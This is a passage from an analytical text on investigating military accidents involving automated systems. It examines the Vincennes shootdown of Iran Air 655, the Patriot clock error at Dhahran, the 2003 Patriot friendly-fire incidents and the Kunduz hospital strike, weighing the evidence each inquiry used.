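| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that operators remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (an air tracker) |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (the combat systems coordinator) |
| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (the tactical information coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
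| 12 to 10 miles, around the launch | 12,400 to 12,950 feet | 6,000–7,000 feet (the air defence coordinator); 7,800 feet (the identification supervisor) |

The operators' early altitude figures were too high and most of their later ones too low, which made a climb look like a dive. Several people also remembered the figure 7,800. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the wreck, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. The operator had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it before the launch. This does not explain why two operators remembered speeds of 445 or 450 knots, when the airliner never exceeded about 385. In the last recorded warning before the launch, the speaker correctly gave its speed as 385.

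### How the inquiry divided the cause

Fogarty found no technical fault that had contributed to the shootdown. He wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

To explain the crew's mistakes, Fogarty asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their advice, he suggested that the tactical information coordinator had become convinced of an attack and had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty wrote that it and other effects of stress "may have played a major role".

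The theory is plausible for a man in a gunfight who believed a fighter was coming, but it is hard to test because almost any false report can count as something an anxious person expected to see. Fogarty offered a simpler alternative, that the coordinator had confused range with altitude or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. At 06:54 the airliner was 12 miles away at a little over 12,000 feet, so a listener who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have thought the approaching aircraft was descending.

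Crowe called Iran's actions "the proximate cause of this accident", a legal phrase for a cause close enough to an injury to carry responsibility for it. He said Iranian boats had started the fighting and Iran had let an airliner fly into it. Even if he was right about both, the mistakes aboard the Vincennes could also have been causes.

Crowe also considered whether those mistakes had mattered. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have been decisive either, because the aircraft was approaching, was not answering and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crist disagreed and wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Both men had the same tapes but had to estimate what Rogers would have done with a correct report,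 which nobody could observe.

Crowe's argument about the F-14 label also depends on treating a standing order as fixed. The aircraft was "assumed hostile" because the order gave that status to everything flying out of Iran, including scheduled airliners. Crist decided to correct the order. If investigators count it as one of the causes, the label may have mattered more, because a crew that did not presume the aircraft was hostile would have needed some other reason to see a threat.

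#### What "functioned as designed" leaves out

The reviewers cleared Aegis but still recommended changes to it. Fogarty asked the Navy to reconsider the large screens so that they could show altitude, and to make the identification device follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. The two most damaging false reports had arisen at these points. Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system in Virginia. Crowe concluded that the captain needed the vital information on one screen and recommended more work on the displays. Carlucci approved the report and sent it to the Navy for action.

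The official finding therefore means that the equipment worked as its designers intended, but it does not rule out that their design choices contributed to the error. The screen in front of Captain Rogers did not show altitude, so he had to use a console or rely on what he heard, and he habitually left the consoles to operators who were better trained to read them.

The tapes contain other signs that the equipment was hard to use. The officer coordinating air defence, who had not completed his qualification for the post, kept pressing buttons in the wrong order while his console prompted him to select a weapon. The missile supervisor asked for a fire-control radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one. These problems did not make anyone mistake an airliner for a fighter, and they can only have delayed the launch. The operators were unlikely to have remembered every wrong button,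 so nobody would have known about these problems without the tapes.

Aegis could also raise automatic alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the crew had set one for inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 miles away and another for those between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 appeared at 47 miles and flew through the second band, yet no aircraft triggered an alert. Fogarty did not explain why. The alerts may have had other conditions, such as a minimum speed, that his summary omits. Another alarm might not have helped a crew that already had too much to attend to, but a report that called the system's performance excellent should have explained why there was no alert.

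Fogarty recommended that nobody be punished. Crist still censured one officer, but Carlucci had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's advice, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's first public release of the investigation.

### Two aircraft called 4474

Fogarty's timeline also contains the main elements of a different explanation, which he did not develop. When the Vincennes detected Flight 655, its computers assigned it track number 4474. About a minute later a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft over Link 11 as track 4131. The Vincennes's system correctly matched the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted the frigate's number and signalled the other ships to drop 4474.

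At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then looked up the airliner by its first number, 4474, would get data on a different plane.

The tapes show that at 06:52 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. His display would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The same console had selected 4474 about five minutes earlier, when the number still belonged to the airliner. The operator may have thought he was returning to the same aircraft, but the tapes do not record his reason or whether he told anyone what he saw.

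The Navy now treats this confusion as central. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asks for an update on 4474 and hears that it is descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but it described a US Navy jet. The account attributes the reassignment to the Aegis computer, whereas Fogarty's timeline records the number arriving in a message from the Manchester. What needed repair depends on which version is right. The fault was in the Vincennes's own software if its computer reused the number, or in how the ships on the link allocated numbers if another ship sent it.

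Fogarty's stated conclusion does not address this possibility. He found that no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at the same time, and inferred that no tracks had been mixed up over the link. He may well have been right about 4131, but the suspect number is 4474, which two aircraft had used one after the other.

Readers in 1988 could not easily have noticed this because the U.S. Department of Defense's public version blanked out the entries on how the link had changed the airliner's number and on the Manchester's message. Those entries appear in a fuller release. The public version kept the entry in which the airliner first appears as 4474, the one in which an operator selects 4474 at 110 miles, and the tactical information coordinator's recollection that the number had changed to 4131. Without the missing entries, the selection at 110 miles seems irrelevant.

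Rogers himself argued for the track-number explanation, and a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School supported it. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, plotted the altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered and compared them with the taped ones. She concluded that the crew had failed to distinguish two aircraft and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had supposed. Her evidence was limited to the public version of the report, a Senate hearing and interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. Her central data were witnesses' memories, some of which Fogarty had already shown to be wrong.

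#### How well the explanation fits

The speeds that two crew members remembered are the best evidence that they were reading the Navy jet's data instead of the airliner's. They remembered 445 and 450 knots, close to the 448 knots the jet was flying when the operator selected it and far from any speed the airliner reached. One altitude also fits, since the air tracker who remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles was badly wrong about the airliner but would have been nearly right about the jet. With so many conflicting memories, a single match could be chance.

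This explanation also has several difficulties. The readout for 4474 would have included a range of 110 miles, which should have puzzled anyone who thought the aircraft was 20 miles away, unless he looked only at altitude and speed. The tactical information coordinator, who did most to spread the reports of a descent, remembered that the airliner's number had changed, so it is not obvious that he would have used the old one. Fogarty's timeline includes only one altitude for the jet from the tapes, so it does not show whether the jet was descending.

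Timing is the most serious problem. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it. He selected it between 06:52 and 06:53, so the track was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest, just when the false altitude reports to Rogers began, by Fogarty's account. On this timing, an operator who called up 4474 in the last 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key would have found nothing.

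The explanation works better for earlier mistakes. Several operators remembered a falling altitude when the aircraft was still at least 20 miles away, and the jet's track was in the system for at least part of that time. Crist, unlike Fogarty, wrote that the captain's air-defence adviser had reported a rapid descent during the last minute and 40 seconds. The old number could plausibly have given the crew a wrong figure early on and made a dive seem credible, but it does not explain the coordinator's final calls well. Those must have another explanation, such as the confusion of range with altitude or the pressure that the doctors described.

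If the track number did mislead someone, Aegis still followed its rules. It correctly merged two reports of one aircraft and displayed an ally's aircraft under the number the ally had sent. The problem would have been that the same number could refer to a different aircraft within five minutes, while people were using it from memory in a noisy room.

### What no tape recorded

The Sides tracked the same airliner without Aegis, which allows a comparison. Its captain, David Carlson, saw the aircraft climbing and decided it was no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for a civilian airliner but did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes him realizing, as the wreckage came down, that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

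Carlson sounds less certain in the evidence from 1988. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, one of his reasons for seeing no threat was his assessment of the F-14's ability to attack ships, which would have been irrelevant if he had already ruled out an F-14. Two of his crew did identify an airliner, and one said that they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember it. The Sides also faced easier conditions, because it was not in the gunfight and the airliner was flying past it rather than towards it. The comparison therefore supports Rogers's critics insofar as another crew read the climb correctly, but it does not show what that crew would have done in his place.

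Carlson's silence is a reason for investigators to look for a system's influence beyond the ship that carries it. If the Navy's account is right, the reputation of Aegis kept a correct judgement from reaching the person who needed it, although the system gave him no false information. The error on the Vincennes itself was the opposite of automation bias, which researchers have since studied in experiments. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude available on his console but trusted his colleagues instead. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

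Investigators could not check his account against the machine recordings. The tapes preserved junior operators' keystrokes in detail, but analysts could extract no data from the computers that ran the large screens and the senior officers' consoles. Investigators therefore had no record of what Rogers, this adviser and the officer directing the fight against the boats did at their consoles.

The recordings also lack much of the conversation. Fogarty's list of recorded circuits does not include the internal ones on which the crew reported the F-14 and the descent. So many people were using these internal circuits that messages had trouble getting through. His timeline contains no exchange in which Rogers asks about 4474, but this does not disprove the Navy's later account, because such an exchange could have taken place on an unrecorded circuit.

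For clarity, Fogarty called the airliner 4131 throughout the report, which makes the gap worse. When a witness describes something about "4131", a reader cannot tell whether the witness used that number, the old one or none. The air tracker remembered announcing a descent without giving a number. His listeners, most of whom were thinking about only one aircraft, would have had to guess which one he meant.

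A complete recording of the consoles and voices could have settled whether Rogers asked about 4474 and who answered him. Crist wrote that the tactical information coordinator's display must have shown a steady climb while the coordinator was calling out a descent. A recording could have established what was on that display, but not whether the coordinator was looking at it.

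## Engineering tests and technical boards: the Patriot missile failures

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby battery of Patriot air-defence missiles did not fire, because its radar had searched the wrong part of the sky. The error was in the computer's arithmetic, unlike on the Vincennes, where people misreported an altitude that the computers had recorded correctly. Investigators could therefore demonstrate the Patriot error without knowing what anyone had seen or believed.

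### The clock at Dhahran

The General Accounting Office (GAO) audited federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes only signals from the range gate, an area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses track of the object.

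The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To use the count in a prediction, the software had to convert it into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. Binary numbers cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the registers in which the computer did its arithmetic held only 24 bits. If one bit stored the sign, the other 23 give a "tenth" that is too small by 0.0000000954. GAO does not show this step, but it reproduces the published error for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second:

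3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's table implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, while its text gives a speed closer to 1,700. Even at the slower speed, the gate would have been about 575 metres off.

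GAO's explanation is incomplete. The prediction depends on the time between two detections, and if the software had converted both times with the same inaccuracy, the errors would have almost cancelled. A shift of hundreds of metres probably means that the software converted time more accurately in one part of its code than in another, but GAO does not say which parts.

The first evidence of the fault came from Israeli batteries, whose commanders used portable data recorders. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Two weeks before the attack, the Israeli data showed the range gate shifting by 20% after eight hours of operation. After the war, GAO's staff checked the Army's explanation by examining the programs and the machine instructions that caused the error. They also took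 part in a simulation, but only to learn how the system worked.

Reproducing a fault in this way proves that the program contains it and shows how large the error becomes under given conditions. Investigators also knew how long the battery had been running, so they could explain why it did not engage the Scud, even without a recording from that night. The clock error was almost certainly a but-for cause of the failure to engage, but investigators could not show that it was a but-for cause of the soldiers' deaths. Even with a correct clock, an interceptor would have had to hit the Scud, and Scuds in that war were difficult targets because they broke up in flight.

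People also had chances to prevent the failure. The Project Office released corrected software on February 16. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't say how long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after 20 hours. Crews could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. In *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines several such accidents, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the failure to the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers.

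### Semi-automatic and automatic

Investigators had a harder task in the 2003 Iraq War, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and a third attacked a battery. This time the software had misidentified targets, and crews had acted on its output.

How much a Patriot crew decides depends on the system's mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system cannot fire until an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot therefore fits the definition of decision-support software in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it is closer to the human-supervised weapons in the Pentagon's directive.

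John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are more aircraft and more ways to confuse them with missiles. When the Army first fielded the Patriot, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic against Scuds in 1991.

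According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war too confident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience. He warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything in that paper. Hawley knows the system unusually well, but his account may be biased because the events vindicated him.

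### The Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry examined the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. It gives the Patriot missile strike as the immediate cause and lists eight contributory factors.

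The software classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a battery sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft carried, because it did not have the codes loaded.

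Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had also logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had replied to any query during its mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off. That left an internal fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have displayed.

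The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board thought this poor connection might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes, the lack of which was another contributory factor.

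The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but included little on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the board found that they had followed those rules.

The last two factors concerned the airspace. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. Better instructions might not have helped this crew, because they did not know that their IFF had failed.

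#### Which factors were necessary

The board did not rank these factors, but its wording reveals how much difference it thought each one made.

| Factor | What the board said about its effect |
|---|---|
| No Mode 4 reply | A reply would have prevented the classification and the attack |
| Firing quickly | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Poor communications | With a better picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
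| No Mode 1 codes | Their absence increased the probability of the accident |
| Return route | With better planning, the aircraft might have flown elsewhere |
| Classification criteria | They should have been much narrower |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to prevent the mistake |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading |

The missing Mode 4 reply passes the but-for test on the board's wording, and firing quickly probably does too. The missing Mode 1 codes are a contributing factor in the looser sense. The summary never states what effect narrower classification criteria would have had, but the board's criticism of the criteria makes little sense unless narrower ones might have excluded the Tornado.

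For the attack to happen, the Tornado had to match the criteria and fail to reply, and the crew had to fire before the aircraft's path changed. If any one of these conditions had not been met, it would probably have landed.

The board's firmest statement about what would have saved the aircraft also depends on a fault that it inferred by elimination. It recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The type of fault affects how much the other factors mattered, because if the power failure disabled Mode 1 too, loading the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference.

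#### What the Americans and the coroner concluded

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that a failure in the Tornado's transponder caused the misidentification. Investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, and they found no negligence. In a statement to Parliament the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) wrote that "no single cause was to blame", and named the Patriot's broad criteria and weak rules as well as the transponder.

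The two governments do not appear to have disagreed about the facts, but they differed in what they treated as fixed, as Crowe and Crist had over the Vincennes. The Army could have changed the criteria and the rules. If investigators treat them only as the conditions in which the battery operated, the British transponder is the only thing left that went wrong.

According to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006), Andrew Walker, the coroner who held the inquest in Oxford in 2006, criticised the placing of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The board had instead faulted the planning of the route. The Tornado might have been kept away from the battery by moving the American unit or by changing how coalition air traffic was routed. Walker also found the crew inadequately trained, whereas the board had called them "fully trained" in the wrong things. He recorded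 a narrative verdict, which sets out the circumstances of a death instead of classifying it, and described the deaths as "entirely avoidable". That description covers all the failures together, so it does not establish how much the software contributed.

### The F/A-18

On April 2, 2003, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. According to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*, Central Command said later that month that it suspected a Patriot. Central Command took 20 months to publish a summary of its investigation.

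The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes that summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the object was a missile, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify which ones.

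Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so batteries left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software then generated a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but detected White's jet instead.

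The two accounts disagree about what the command centre ordered. If Hawley is right, a precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second, because with the launchers on standby, a routine order had the same effect as a command to fire. A recording of the order and a log of the mode and launcher settings could show which account is correct.

They also disagree about what the software got wrong. Central Command said it misread a real aircraft, while Hawley said it displayed a missile where there was none. Ding describes a mechanism that might reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile paths, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the two batteries' agreement was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both. When several systems agreed on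 a target, investigators therefore need to check whether the systems shared a source of error.

According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation came from hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman told reporters that no discipline was warranted. These accounts can both be true, since a commander does not have to accept a board's advice.

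### Why the war made false alarms likely

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed all three incidents together. The board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) lists understanding the causes of every friendly-fire incident among the task force's tasks, but the task force reported that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". It named three shortfalls instead.

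Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in a month when the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties.

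With such numbers, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms relative to real ones. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. That rate is hypothetical, but the real outcome was fairly similar. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Ding's figure of three in 12 includes the incident in which the Patriot did not fire.

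That incident took place between the two shootdowns. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that he bombed the radar, and nobody was hurt. The Patriot influenced someone outside its own crew, as Aegis may have influenced the captain of the Sides. Ding writes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. But the attack also depended on the pilot misidentifying the battery, which the task force's public summary does not explain.

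The numbers show why such accidents were likely in that war, but investigators still need the track data from an incident to establish why the software misidentified a particular aircraft.

#### Could a better crew have stopped it?

The task force recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is doubtful, because people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and intervening in time when it is wrong. He led the Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, which began with a general's question about how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The general worried about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Ding reports that as the review widened to cover 20 years of the Patriot's development, its conclusions shifted from the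 operators to flawed concepts in the original design.

Ding thinks that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. That may be too pessimistic for the Tornado, which the British board thought a delay alone would probably have saved. But waiting is an obvious choice only in hindsight. A crew that always waits will sometimes do so when the missile is real, and these crews had learned to trust the symbol on the screen. That trust came partly from the Army's training, so an inquiry that lists "operator error" separately from the system's design may be counting one problem twice.

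### When the classifier works as designed

If engineers reran the Patriot software on the Tornado's flight path, it would presumably label the aircraft an "anti-radiation missile" again. This would show that the computer had not malfunctioned. It would also suggest that the software could mislabel other friendly aircraft that descended in the same way and gave no IFF reply.

To learn whether the design contributed, engineers have to change it. They could narrow the criteria to the missiles Iraq was thought to have and check whether the Tornado still matched. They would also have to run tracks of real missiles through the narrower version, because criteria that exclude every aircraft may also miss missiles. The Ministry of Defence's summary mentions no such test, so its finding about the criteria appears to be expert judgement, though a reasonable one. Investigators depend even more on replay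 when the system is a modern image classifier, because engineers cannot read its learned parameters as they could the Patriot's explicit rules.

A test that fails to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence than one that reproduces it, because a fault that depends on vibration, heat or the position of a second radar can easily disappear in a laboratory. The Tornado's IFF passed its check on the ground and, if the board was right, failed in flight.

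Tests run before an accident can be more revealing. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that operational testing had already shown that the Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in operators' training. The test results cannot prove what happened to the Tornado, but they show that the danger was known, and hindsight could not have influenced them.

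Ding argues that boards of inquiry seldom look this far back because their members are usually military operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials. He notes that the 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. Matt Jaffe, a former RCA engineer, told Ding that in the 1970s he had pushed unsuccessfully for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe's recollection is decades old and flatters him, but the display did lack that indicator, which matters because the crew mistook a climb for a descent.

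The British board is a partial exception, because it put the Patriot's classification criteria first on its list. It may have done so more readily because the criteria were another country's.

Ding attributes the failures to the Pentagon's practice of buying software in a fixed sequence, from specification to delivery, in which operators first try it when it is too late to change much. This fits the Patriot's history, but it is hard to show that earlier feedback would have prevented these deaths. His example of a better process is flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. As he acknowledges, a mistake there might have left an aircraft without fuel support, which is a different kind of risk from firing on a friendly jet.

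By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks before a launch, and taught crews to question its classifications. Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### What the public never received

The British public received a six-page summary of the Tornado inquiry. The Ministry of Defence states in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* that it will release no further details, at the request of both families. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Central Command's public summary on the F/A-18 did not explain why the software and the crews had identified the jet as a missile, which is the main thing an outsider would need to know.

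Militaries can disclose more than this. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s, the Navy's command investigation became public. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

GAO published the register size, running times and resulting errors for the Dhahran failure, so anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. People outside the two governments cannot repeat the analysis of the Tornado shootdown without the classification criteria and the recorded track.

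## Interviews and documents: the command investigation of the Kunduz hospital strike

The US military disclosed much more about its attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, than about the Patriot shootdowns. Early on October 3, 2015, an AC-130U gunship, a propeller aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, destroyed the main building of a trauma centre. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran the centre and later counted 42 dead. The crew thought they were firing at a building that the Taliban had occupied, about 400 metres from the hospital.

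The decision-support software in this case was the part of the gunship's fire-control system that turned map coordinates into a direction for the sensors, giving the crew a suggested place to look. No program had recommended the hospital as a target. The software's output was wrong at first and correct later, but the crew did not follow it either time.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, ordered a command investigation led by Major General William Hickman. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, Hickman's team visited the hospital and interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff, Afghan soldiers, the aircrew and officers at every level of command. The team also had recordings of the crew's conversations and more than 3,000 pages of documents. Campbell presented the main findings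 at a press conference in November 2015, and Central Command released a redacted report the following April.

### How the crew chose the wrong building

The Taliban had taken much of Kunduz that week. By Campbell's account, Afghan special forces planned to clear several sites on the night of October 2, including a former headquarters of the NDS, Afghanistan's intelligence service. They asked for American air support. The US Special Forces commander agreed to have it ready, but he stayed at a police compound and could not see the NDS building or the hospital from there.

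The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early because of a report that troops were under fire. Its crew left without a full briefing or the no-strike list. During the flight a data link failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages, though they could still talk by radio.

The crew believed they had been fired on with a missile over Kunduz, and they moved to an orbit about eight miles away. The Afghan forces supplied the correct coordinates of the NDS building, which the Americans on the ground passed to the aircraft. When the crew entered the coordinates, the system pointed the sensors at an open field more than 300 metres from the building. Campbell said the sensors were less accurate at the longer range. The field was obviously not a headquarters, so the crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly fitted the Afghans' description.

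When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the real NDS building, so the crew now had two possible targets. After an exchange with the ground commander and his joint terminal attack controller, the specialist who directs aircraft from the ground, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital.

A minute before firing, the gunship's crew radioed their headquarters at Bagram airfield and gave the hospital's coordinates as their target. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's correct location, but nobody noticed the match. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 and, according to the investigation, fired 211 rounds.

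### Two durations and two death tolls

MSF (2015) published its own review a month after the attack, based on staff interviews, phone records, emails and satellite pictures. The review differs from the military's account on several points.

| | US military | MSF |
|---|---|---|
| First shots | About 2:08 | Between 2:00 and 2:08 |
| Last shots | About 2:38 | Between about 3:00 and 3:15 |
| Duration | About half an hour | About an hour, or longer by some accounts |
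| Deaths | At least 30 | At least 30 in November 2015; 42 by April 2016 |

The death tolls are easy to reconcile. MSF first counted 30 dead (10 patients, 13 staff and 7 bodies burned beyond recognition) and warned that there might be more remains in the rubble. Central Command continued to use its investigation's figure and noted that nobody had independently verified MSF's later count. On the day the report was released, the Defense Department's own news service was less cautious and gave the toll as 42 (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*).

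The difference in duration is harder to explain. People under fire often misjudge how long it lasts, so the staff's estimates of an hour are weak evidence on their own. But MSF also has a phone log, which shows that its Kabul office texted Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, at 2:56 to insist that the strikes stop. Kabul did not report that the firing had ended until 3:13. The log is good evidence of when people sent messages, but the senders were in Kabul and New York and may have learned late that the shooting was over. New York was still calling the Pentagon about "ongoing" strikes at 3:14. The aircraft's records should have been better evidence of the duration. When the report came out, MSF (2016) published a list of questions that asked the military to reconcile the two durations.

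The official accounts also differ about how the attack ended. In Central Command's summary, the ground commander realised the mistake and halted the strike at about 2:38. Campbell had said that the headquarters and the commander realised this at 2:37, when the gunship had already stopped firing. If Campbell was right, the crew finished the attack before the warnings could stop it.

### What the finding of human error rests on

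The investigation concluded that "a combination of human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures" had caused the strike. Garamone's report on the same investigation lists communications and equipment failures before human error, so the order of the causes is a poor guide to how much each one mattered.

The best evidence of human error comes from what people said and did before they knew about the hospital. The crew's message to Bagram shows that the decisive information reached an office that could have checked it. The crew also had the right building in view before they switched back to the hospital. Campbell added that the crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital, another sign that they had the wrong place.

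Documents support much of the finding about processes. MSF had emailed the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials on September 29, and the Pentagon and the US Army had confirmed receiving them. The hospital's entry in the no-strike database was correct, so the failure came later, in getting that information to the crew, who had taken off without it.

There is less public evidence about the equipment. The loss of the data link would have been obvious at both ends, but Campbell did not explain what caused it. He attributed the sensors' error to distance without describing any test. Engineers could have tested this explanation by flying another gunship eight miles from a known point and entering that point's coordinates.

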